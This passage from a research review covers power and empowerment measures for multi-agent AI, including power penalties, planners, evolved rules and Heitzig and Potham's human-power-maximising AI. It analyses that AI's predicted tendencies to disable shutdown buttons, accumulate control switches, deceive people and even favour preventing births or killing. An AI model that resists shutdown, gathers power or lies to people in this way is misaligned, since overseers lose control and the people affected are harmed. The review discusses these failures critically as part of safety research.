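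A larger version of the game has several levels of caution. The best action normally earns 3 when λ is below 0.2, 2.5 when it is between 0.2 and 0.4, 2 when it is between 0.4 and 0.67, and 1.5 when it is between 0.67 and 1. The designer can't tell from the measure of power which level of caution to prefer.

Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including those the agents would reach only after something had gone wrong. A failure should probably make agents trust one another less. But if the penalty applied only at the start, agents might work separately until one failed, then form a fragile assembly line because nothing discouraged them from trusting one another any more.

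A larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup and share the reward. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot farther away. If one agent uses the shared pot, the pair can make nine soups in an episode, but the other agent can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they can make only eight. In a variant, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points.

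| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 1 | Power over agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, with power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, with power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the soup game, with λ = 0.25, the agents gave up 10% of their reward and the power over each of them fell by about 60%. The power figures can exceed the total reward because they count the same soup again at every step where the other agent could ruin it. In the explosion game, the agents gave up a similar amount of reward and almost eliminated the risk of disaster. Without the penalty, the figures varied greatly among the five runs, partly because chance determined which agent used the shared pot.

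The explosion results used a λ of 0.0001, at which an agent loses 10 points for each step it is exposed to an explosion. Li and Dennis also tried a simpler method that, with probability λ, replaced an agent's action with a hostile one during training. Because λ was so low, the agents saw too few hostile actions to learn from, and power remained high. The method that succeeded calculates the penalty at every step, but this requires a simulator that the designer can reset.

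The penalty gives agents a reason to reduce the power that others have over them, but no direct reason to reduce their own power over others. This makes little difference in Overcooked, because both agents receive the same reward. In system B from the gate example, however, agents 2 and 3 would receive the penalty for agent 1's control of the gate but could do nothing about it. Agent 1 could give up control, but it would receive no penalty for keeping it. When agents have separate goals, a designer would do better to penalise the agent that holds the power.

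### Rewarding an assistant for a bystander's empowerment

Yang and colleagues found in their test worlds that an assistant that serves one person can reduce the empowerment of others nearby. As a preliminary remedy, they tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally.

The test used 110 new layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. When the assistant considered only the user, it disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also reached the goal more often overall, but the user reached it significantly less often.

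Adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment together doesn't guarantee that the bystander keeps any particular amount of control. If an action raises the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 2 bits to 1, the total rises from 3 bits to 4, so the assistant still has a reason to take it. A designer who wants to protect the bystander could instead require the assistant to leave the bystander at least as much empowerment as under a reference policy, though the amount protected would then depend on which policy the designer chose.

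Equal weights also become harder to defend as the number of bystanders grows. With nine bystanders, an assistant that weighted everyone equally would give its user only a tenth of the total weight, and few people would want to pay for it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a worse outcome for its user may be better aligned with the interests of society, but they leave open whose interests it should serve. They also point out that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowded place.

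### Planners that set taxes and allocations

A designer can also leave the agents' rewards alone and give the measure to a planner, which changes the rules under which the agents earn those rewards. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system with two levels of learning, in which self-interested agents learn how to earn money in a simulated economy while a planner learns how to tax them. This is difficult to train because the taxes change what the agents should do, and the agents' responses change which taxes work best.

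In simple economies, the planner found solutions that economists had already derived from theory. In a more complex one, where agents gathered materials, traded and built houses, it improved the trade-off between equality and productivity. The agents specialised in different kinds of work and learned to game the taxes. Later versions of the system dealt with subsidies and pandemic policy.

The AI Economist's planner can maximise equality multiplied by productivity, which gives it less reason to level down than equality alone would. With the standard formula for equality and the sum of all gaps, $D$, the product is

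$$E \times \sum_i R^i = \sum_i R^i - \frac{D}{2N}$$

For (4, 4, 10), $D$ is 24, so the product is 18 − 24/6 = 14. Cutting the richest agent to 4 makes all three equal but reduces the product to 12. Taking 4 units from the richest agent and giving 2 to each of the others raises the product to 18. If high taxes made the agents work less, the planner would still accept a total as low as 14 in exchange for perfect equality.

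The protection against levelling down is weak in large groups. Destroying one unit of the richest agent's return lowers the product by only $1/N$, or 0.01 in a group of 100. If equality uses the $N-1$ version of the Gini coefficient, the product doesn't fall at all. Returns of (4, 4, 10) and (4, 4, 4) then both score 12, so the planner has no reason to prefer one over the other. A designer who wants stronger protection could use an objective that gives every agent's return a substantial weight, however rich the agent is.

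In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) tested a planner with groups of four people who shared a pool of resources. In every round, the planner divided some or all of the pool among the players, who decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew, up to a limit on the size of the pool. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then trained the planner on these virtual players to maximise the total that players kept, without including equality in its objective.

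They compared the planner with three fixed rules in 160 groups of new players, 40 for each method. One rule divided the pool equally, another divided it in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the third, a mixed rule, averaged the two.

| Method | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
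| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares let players keep everything they received and rely on others to refill the pool, so the pool usually ran out. Proportional shares left some players stuck with nothing, because a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and so had nothing to return. The trained planner gave less to players who had returned little but soon included them again, and it gave out more when the pool was full. Under the planner, players kept about 150% more in total than under proportional shares.

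Inequality was lowest under the rules that led to collapse, because nobody ended up with much. A planner trained to minimise the Gini coefficient would have had little reason to prevent collapse. The trained planner produced a lower Gini coefficient than the proportional rule, although it was trained only to increase the total. Among its games that lasted to the end, those with a higher total tended to be more equal. Keeping everyone involved was a good way to increase the total in this game, but in other settings a planner might increase it more by concentrating resources on the most productive player.

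The researchers then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it, which performed about as well and was more popular with players. So the people affected by a planner may not need to accept a neural network they can't understand.

### Rules evolved against a score

A planner for language models can write the rules in ordinary language. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and revise rules for a simulated society, keeping the versions that scored best. The agents' weights never changed.

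Six agents in two teams gathered materials for 40 turns on a small grid. They could cooperate, send messages, steal or attack. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so at most two could survive. The researchers scored each society as

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the share of the projects completed, $V$ is the share of agents still alive and $C$ is the frequency of conflict. The search ran for 30 iterations, and the researchers compared the best rules with three other sets.

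| Rules | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hoard and protect yourself | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% |

The evolved rules scored more than twice as high as the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, but the whole gain came from productivity. Both eliminated conflict, and neither could raise survival above 33% because the overseer always removed four agents. Once conflict reached zero, the search was in effect optimising only productivity.

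It did so by making the rules specific. The most important evolved rule required agents to deposit any needed materials immediately. Agents told only to be helpful spent 62.2% of their actions on social activity, mostly messages, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents following the same clear rules can predict one another and have less need to talk. This is plausible for a small game with a fixed task, but agents that rarely communicate might struggle when something unexpected happens.

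The comparison with Claude's rules is less informative. The researchers describe Claude as knowing the objective, but in the prompt they publish, they explain the game without mentioning the score and say there is no explicit winner. The evolutionary search received the score of every set of rules it tried, so its advantage may come from knowing what to optimise as well as from repeated revision.

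The score also omits some things that the researchers consider necessary for success. They count a society as a failure if one team dies out, but the formula gives the same credit for two survivors from one team as for one survivor from each. It doesn't include inequality or power either. People can read the evolved rules and look for such problems, which is an advantage over a neural network, but they still have to think of what the score leaves out.

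### Rewards learned from group outcomes

Many group measures are known only at the end of an episode, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Caftory and colleagues address this by training a neural network to turn a judgement about the whole episode into a reward for each step. They tested the method on Perolat and colleagues' apple game.

The agents first play many episodes, and a program scores each one on a measure such as equality. The network then learns from pairs of episodes. It predicts a reward for every observation and action, adds these rewards up and should give the better episode the higher total. If the totals are $s_x$ and $s_y$, the predicted probability that episode $x$ is better is

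$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the actual rankings. Meanwhile, each agent learns to maximise its own predicted reward from what it can observe. The group measure determines what the agent learns to do, even though the agent never sees it.

Agents that learned only from the apples they ate ruined the commons and didn't recover, while agents trained on predicted rewards for efficiency learned to harvest sustainably. In one version of the method, the network gave a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with others nearby, although nobody had programmed in how apples grow back.

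When the researchers optimised efficiency alone, equality steadily fell in one of the two versions as efficiency improved. Optimising efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high in both versions without reducing efficiency. They report similar success from combining efficiency with sustainability or peace.

This is promising, but the comparison is limited. The baseline agents used a learning algorithm that got stuck in the tragedy, whereas agents using an older algorithm eventually recovered without any group measure, as in Perolat and colleagues' original experiment. Caftory and colleagues also didn't compare their method with simpler ones, such as giving every agent the group's average reward. They used a computed score for every judgement, and people would give noisier and less consistent feedback. The method might also not work as well when agents have different roles.

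### One-bit danger signals

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a bad outcome but can't give it a precise score. Gallego tested whether a language model could learn from a single bit of feedback that marks an action as dangerous. The experiments used versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, which have both visible and hidden returns.

The model plans its actions, gets a warning after each dangerous step, and then rewrites its instructions before trying again. It never receives the hidden return. Gallego ran three rounds of three episodes and compared this method with fixed instructions and with a version that reflected only on the visible reward. The table gives the median hidden return in the last round for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

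| World | Fixed instructions | Reflection on reward only | Reflection with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Disabling an off switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Item that makes later actions random | −4 | 44 | 44 |

Warnings led to the best or joint-best result in every world. In the boat race, the model behaved well with fixed instructions, but reflection on reward alone led it to go the wrong way round the track. Gallego concludes that reflection without a safety signal can make behaviour worse. However, the version without warnings received a message after every episode stating that there had been no safety warnings, even when it had acted dangerously. This false reassurance may explain part of the decline.

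The method worked fairly well despite false alarms. When half of all safe steps also produced a warning, the hidden return fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the world with the absent supervisor. Gallego didn't test missed warnings, which could be more harmful because the model would have no evidence of the danger.

All of these tests had only one agent. In a group, an evaluator could send a warning whenever the Gini coefficient rose above a limit, but each agent would have to work out whether its own action was responsible. If three agents all harvest heavily and receive the same warning, they might all stop, or each might wait for the others to stop. The evaluator could warn only the agent whose action had made the most difference, but would first need to compare what happened with what would have happened without each agent's action.

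### Giving the goal to one agent

When all the agents in a group share a goal, each may leave it to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up to Shen, Zhu and colleagues' study of AI organisations. Their main test reused that study's task, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A team of one manager and eight coders had to build software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The instructions included both goals, but no program could meet both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

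Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But better models didn't always have larger gaps. On the news recommendation task, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others.

The researchers tried many remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any file, helped more, but on its own it gave uneven results with two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting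 out the safety requirements, which the manager wrote before work began.

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix the problem. The table shows each arrangement's gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged across models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

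| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Accounting for the three behaviours removes most of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's. This fits the explanation that members of ordinary teams kept to their own modules and left the safety of the whole program to somebody else. The document seems to work differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. The evidence for the explanation about ordinary teams would be stronger if the model that read the transcripts hadn't had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. The three behaviours also explained much less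 of the gap in the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues found similar benefits when they appointed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command in the consultancy tasks with Claude Opus 4.1. They used only Anthropic models and assigned the roles through prompts, without further training. They aimed only to restore the choices a single agent would make. In the sepsis task, catching more cases meant treating more patients and spending more money, so the highest safety score wasn't necessarily the best result.

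A safety lead also changes how control is divided within the team. An agent that can edit every file can undo everyone else's work, so if it fails or an attacker takes it over, the damage could be greater than with an ordinary coder. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the lead block a release but not rewrite the program. But the lead would then depend on the other coders to fix the problems it found, and coders in ordinary teams often didn't fix them.

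## An AI whose only objective is human power

In the experiments described so far, designers gave a measure to agents that already had a task, or to a planner that set rules for them. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI whose only task is to increase people's power. They argue that people's preferences keep changing and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, so the AI would not try to find out what anyone currently wants. By making a wide range of goals attainable, it could be useful to people whatever they turned out to want.

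Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that empowers one user can disempower a bystander. The objective addresses this problem by covering everyone the AI affects. Heitzig and Potham published the proposal in 2025, and in their 2026 revision they derived most of its formulas from axioms.

### One person's power

The calculation starts with a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is something that could be true of the world, such as the person being in the garden. For each goal $g$, the AI predicts what person $h$ would do if they were pursuing it, and works out their chance of success from the current state $s$:

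$$C_h(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is true in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the episode ends in } s \text{ without } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, given how the AI and everyone else behave. The discount rate $\gamma_h$ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less if it takes longer to reach. The person's power, in bits, combines the chances for all the goals on the list:

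$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Suppose $\zeta$ is 2 and delays don't matter. A person who can choose between two goals, and is sure to achieve whichever they choose, has a power of $\log_2(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ bit. If a coin toss decides which of the two comes about, each has a chance of 1/2 and the person's power is $\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = -1$ bit.

| Situation | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
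|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| Choice between two certain goals | 1 | 1 |
| Two goals, with a coin toss to decide between them | 0 | −1 |
| Choice between two coins, each with two outcomes of its own | 1 | 0 |

Several axioms lead to this formula. If the names of the goals don't matter, and a goal with the same chance of being achieved in two situations never affects which of them gives more power, then power must depend on a sum with one term for each goal. If unattainable goals add nothing, and multiplying every chance by the same factor never changes the ranking of situations, each term must be the chance raised to some exponent $\zeta$. A preference for reliability requires $\zeta$ to be above 1. The logarithm is needed to make a person's power across two unrelated situations the sum of their powers in each.

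The axioms don't determine how far above 1 $\zeta$ should be. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. At that value, if exactly one of $k$ goals must come about, power ranges from $-\log_2 k$, when the outcome is left to chance, to $\log_2 k$, when the person chooses it.

Because measured power can be negative, the AI can raise someone's measured power by replacing chance with certainty, even if the person gets no say in the result. In the first and third rows of the table, the person has no influence, but their measured power is one bit higher in the first.

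Unlike measures based on information, the formula reflects when people stop getting what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe controls that, 90% of the time, give a person whichever of two goals they want. If someone swaps the controls and the person keeps using them as before, an observer can still learn as much about the person's goal, but the person's chance of reaching it falls to zero.

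### The power of a population

The AI combines everyone's power into a single score:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A person's term in the sum shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power have the most influence on the score. If $\xi = 1$ and two people have 2 bits of power each, each term is 1/4, the sum is 1/2 and the score is 1.

| Power of two people (bits) | Score with ξ = 1 |
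|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 and 0 | −0.58 |

The axioms resemble those for individual power. It doesn't matter who has which amount of power, more power for anyone is better, and people whose power stays the same don't affect a comparison. Adding someone with unlimited power makes no difference, and delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change how the AI ranks two situations. To get the exponential form, Heitzig and Potham add either the Pigou–Dalton condition, applied to bits of power, or an axiom that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. The choice of $\xi$ remains a value judgement.

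The Pigou–Dalton condition favours moving bits of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, but an AI would usually distribute money or equipment instead. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI divides one unit of a resource between two people, and a share of $m$ gives a person $m^2$ bits. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other 0. With $\xi = 1$, the AI would give everything to one person, as the last two rows of the table show. With $\xi = 4$, it would split the resource equally. It would also do so with $\xi = 1$ if each extra unit of the resource added no more power than the previous one.

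Heitzig and Potham wanted to protect each person's last bit of power, which is the difference between one choice and none. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and $\xi$ is 1, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI takes away the first person's last bit, that person's term alone becomes 1. The other term can shrink but never reaches zero, so the sum ends up above 1 and the score falls, however much power the second person gains. More generally, gains to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss as long as

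$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

This protects people much less than it may seem to. With $\xi = 1$, it rules out taking someone's last bit of power to benefit one other person, but not to benefit two. If three people start with 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the score improves. To rule out such trades when a million other people benefit, $\xi$ would have to be about 20, and for eight billion it would have to be about 33. The score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

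The protection is stronger when the others are already powerful. If they all have 10 bits, each of their terms is 1/1024, so even unlimited gains to 512 of them would not compensate for one person losing their last bit.

### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

An AI that looked only at the present could empower people today in ways that left them helpless tomorrow. The long-term score therefore covers the current and all later states, $s_t, s_{t+1}, \dots$:

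$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

The formula combines time steps much as the population score combines people, so a bad period weighs more than a good one. Suppose $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 1 and there is no discounting. If the population score is 1 at each of two steps, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and $L$ is 0. If it is 2 at one step and 0 at the other, the sum is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 and $L$ is −0.32, so the AI prefers steady power.

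This preference doesn't follow from the axioms for time, which also allow formulas that are indifferent to swings or even favour them. The same is true of uncertainty. In both cases, Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious formula because they wanted the AI to avoid inequality over time and to reduce risk. The complete objective has several settings that somebody has to choose:

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the 2025 simulation |
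|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | How much a goal still counts if it takes longer to reach | 0.99 |
| $\zeta$ | How much reliability matters | 2 |
| $\xi$ | How much priority people with little power get | 1 |
| $\gamma_r$ | How much later power counts | 0.99 |
| $\eta$ | How strongly the AI avoids swings in power | 1.1 |
| $\rho$ | How strongly the AI avoids uncertainty | 1 |
| $\beta_r$ | How strictly the AI chooses the best-scoring action | 5 |

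The last setting is soft maximisation, where the AI chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$ instead of always taking the action with the highest score. $Q(a)$ is the long-term score the AI predicts after that action. With $\beta_r = 5$, the AI is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely to choose an action that is one bit better, but only about 1.4 times as likely to choose one that is 0.1 bits better.

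Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for this. The measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might sacrifice them. Trying other actions also helps the AI correct its picture of the world.

However, soft maximisation gives little protection against large errors. If a flaw in the measure makes a harmful action look one bit better than a harmless alternative, the AI will choose the harmful one 97% of the time. Soft maximisation can also lead to bad choices when the measure is right. If there are 100 harmful actions, each one bit worse than the single best action, the AI will choose a harmful one 76% of the time.

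Heitzig and Potham discuss a related danger. If the AI can reach a switch that destroys the world, it has some chance of flipping it. They suggest that the AI plan as if it will make frequent mistakes, so that it stays away from such switches, but then choose its actions more strictly than it planned for.

### Commitments, menus and confirmation

Heitzig and Potham worked out how the AI would behave in a series of small examples. In one, it can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. If it simply does A, the outcome is certain and the person's power is 0. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, and their power is −1. If it labels the buttons and commits to doing whichever task the person selects, a person who always presses the right button has a power of 1. The AI therefore has a reason to make its behaviour predictable and follow instructions, although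 nobody told it to.

The result depends on how competent the AI thinks the person is. If the person presses the right button with probability $p$, their power is $\log_2(2p^2)$, which is above 0 only if $p$ is above 0.71. An AI that expected a lower $p$ would choose a task itself instead of offering buttons.

The AI would also limit the number of options it offers. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. Suppose a person is $e^{\beta_h}$ times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. Their power is then highest when the number of options is

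$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 19.

| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

Heitzig and Potham describe this as not overwhelming people, but with the "best" menu the person gets the wrong thing nearly half the time. Raising $\zeta$ from 2 to 5 would reduce the menu to about 5 options. Many people would probably prefer that, which suggests that 2 may be too low, even though it is mathematically convenient.

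An AI can also deal with mistakes by asking for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the AI starts again whenever two answers conflict. With a discount rate of 0.99, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI would therefore ask once. In the 2025 version, which left out the delay in the final, successful round, the AI would ask twice. An AI that cares about later power would ask more often, because the person keeps their choice until the AI acts.

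The AI would sometimes withhold an option for the person's own good. In one example, the AI can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake and the AI's discount rate is 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would probably approve, but similar reasoning could apply to anyone who wants, even after careful thought, to give up options, for example by joining a monastery or making a binding promise.

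Heitzig and Potham tested only a small part of this in a simulation. A person on a grid stood behind a locked door, and their goal could be any open cell. The AI knew how the person would move toward each possible goal, but not which one they had. The researchers first trained a model of the person's behaviour, then trained the AI on the power score. In all five runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

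The AI stepping aside is a good sign, because nobody had programmed it to do so and it received no reward for the person's actual goal. But the simulation had only one person, so it could not test how the AI would trade one person's power against another's. The AI also had no way to deceive anybody, and nobody could switch it off.

### Resisting destruction, gaining power and misleading people

Heitzig and Potham also make less reassuring predictions. In one example, the AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually enables the pause button, because being able to pause and restart the AI gives the person extra options, and disables the destroy button, because a person who destroyed the AI would lose its help for good.

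Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the AI's help. If the person has a 1% chance of pressing the destroy button at each step, the AI disables that button however little its help adds. If the chance is 0.1%, the AI leaves the button enabled, provided the person could attain at least about 92 goals without the AI's help. In the 2026 version, where the person can attain 90 goals alone and 100 with help, the AI disables even the pause button if it expects the person to press it at more than about one step in eleven.

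The AI uses its own estimate of how useful it is to decide whether to resist being shut down. If that estimate is too high, the AI has more reason to resist just when people have more reason to shut it down. A user who wants to shut down a faulty AI would find it hard to accept that the AI was resisting to protect their options.

The AI could also become more powerful than the people it serves. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands over the ones they can read and keeps the rest, since handing over unreadable switches would only delay opening the next box. If each box contains ten switches and people can read four, then after ten boxes people have 40 switches and the AI has 60. The AI normally leaves its own switches alone, but it will use them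 if it needs to in order to open the next box.

The score doesn't register this shift in relative power, because it measures what people can attain given how the AI actually plans to behave. Like the kind master discussed by republican philosophers, the AI could harm people if it changed its behaviour, but the score ignores this. Oberman's worst-case measure, which assumes a hostile advisor, would show the danger. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might at any time break down or start working against human power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, and probably also to avoid collecting dangerous switches.

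A third example concerns what people believe about one another. Two people each choose whether to cooperate, and their choices determine their chances of reaching their goals.

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| First person defects | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

Each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so if their beliefs are correct, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the AI convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this deception raises the population score from −3.32 to −1.83, so the AI has a reason to lie.

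Both people think they are making the best of a bad situation, and the one who would otherwise have cooperated alone does much better. Even so, both have lost the ability to decide based on the truth, and the score doesn't count that ability as power. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of one another and what they do. This would discourage the lie, but human power would then no longer be the AI's only objective.

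They argue that it isn't clear whether such behaviours are undesirable, because the AI would engage in them only when doing so increased human power as measured by the score. This is reassuring only if the score captures what matters about power, and they expect it to miss something. They say the approach might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward, and call for thorough, independent attempts to find its flaws. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that the measure of individual power is a safe objective on its own.

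### Models of the world, of people and of who counts

The AI can't observe anyone's power directly. It calculates power from a model of the world, which has to predict what would happen under many goals that people may never pursue. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but wrong models, leading to a kind of wishful thinking by the AI. For instance, if the model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open, the AI has no reason to fetch the key.

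The list of goals matters just as much. Choosing among eight wallpaper colours gives a person 3 bits of power if each colour is a separate goal, while choosing whether to have an operation gives only 1 bit. An AI that could offer only one of these choices would offer the wallpaper. A designer could correct this by weighting important goals more heavily. The 2026 version suggests an intermediate approach in which the AI gradually learns what people want and weights the goals accordingly. This would bring back some of the guesswork about preferences that the proposal was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI that can influence the list might game it.

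An AI that underestimates people's competence may make decisions for them, as in the example with the buttons. Overestimating their competence is also harmful. If the AI assumes that $\beta_h$ is 5, it will offer 147 options and expect the person to pick the right one about half the time. If the true value is 3, the person will succeed only 12% of the time.

The 2025 version deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that people expect the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. This is meant to give the AI a stronger reason to make commitments, and it may do so, but it also makes the predictions of what people can attain less accurate.

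Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that who counts as human and how to treat changes in the population are difficult questions. They are urgent here because every person adds a positive term to the sum in the formula, which lowers the score. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each have a score of 1. If a third person with 2 bits is born, the score drops to 0.42. If instead one of the original two dies and the AI stops counting them, the score rises to 2. An AI that maximised this score could therefore have a reason to prevent births or even to kill people.

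A designer could count the dead as having a power of 0, and the death would then lower the score from 1 to −0.32. But this doesn't solve the problem of births, and leaving future people out would mean ignoring their power. The score also rises if the AI fails to recognise someone as human, and it rises most if that person has very little power.

The long-term score has a similar problem with time, because every extra moment lowers it. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 1 and there is no discounting, ten steps with a population score of 1 give an $L$ of −2.32, while an episode that ends after one step with a score of 0 gives an $L$ of 0. An AI might therefore prefer a bad ending to a long and fairly good future. Heitzig and Potham avoid this in their examples by treating a coma or the AI's destruction as a state that continues forever. A designer would have to do the same for every possible catastrophe,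 including ones nobody had thought of.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using the score as a limit instead of an objective. The AI could help its users with ordinary tasks as long as it didn't reduce long-term human power. It would then have less reason to collect switches or mislead people to raise the score. It might still resist shutdown if it predicted that people would lose power without it. The limit might also be impossible to meet, for example when people are about to lose power whatever the AI does.

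## The case for keeping some measures out of training

Even if Heitzig and Potham's AI used the power score only as a limit, the score would still shape what the AI did. An evaluator can instead keep a measure out of training altogether and use it as an independent test.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

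*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four versions of the problem that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional version, a high score is partly luck. In the extremal version, the measure works for ordinary cases but not for extreme ones. In the causal version, someone raises the measure without improving what it stands for, as in levelling down. In the adversarial version, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure, for example by splitting into two identities to change its voting index.

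The regressional version occurs even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a design for a multi-agent system has a true value $G$, and the evaluator's measure is $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is an independent error. Both $G$ and $\xi$ are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. Because they have the same distribution, a given score is as likely to come from one as from the other, so their expected values given that score must be equal. They also have to add up to the score, so

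$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

A design that scores 20 therefore has an expected true value of 10. If $G$ has variance $a$ and the error has variance $b$, the expected true value is a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the score, so a more precise measure needs a smaller discount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a more general formula for errors correlated with the true value.

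Now suppose the evaluator tests several designs and keeps the one with the highest score. The table assumes that $G$ and $\xi$ each have a standard deviation of 10.

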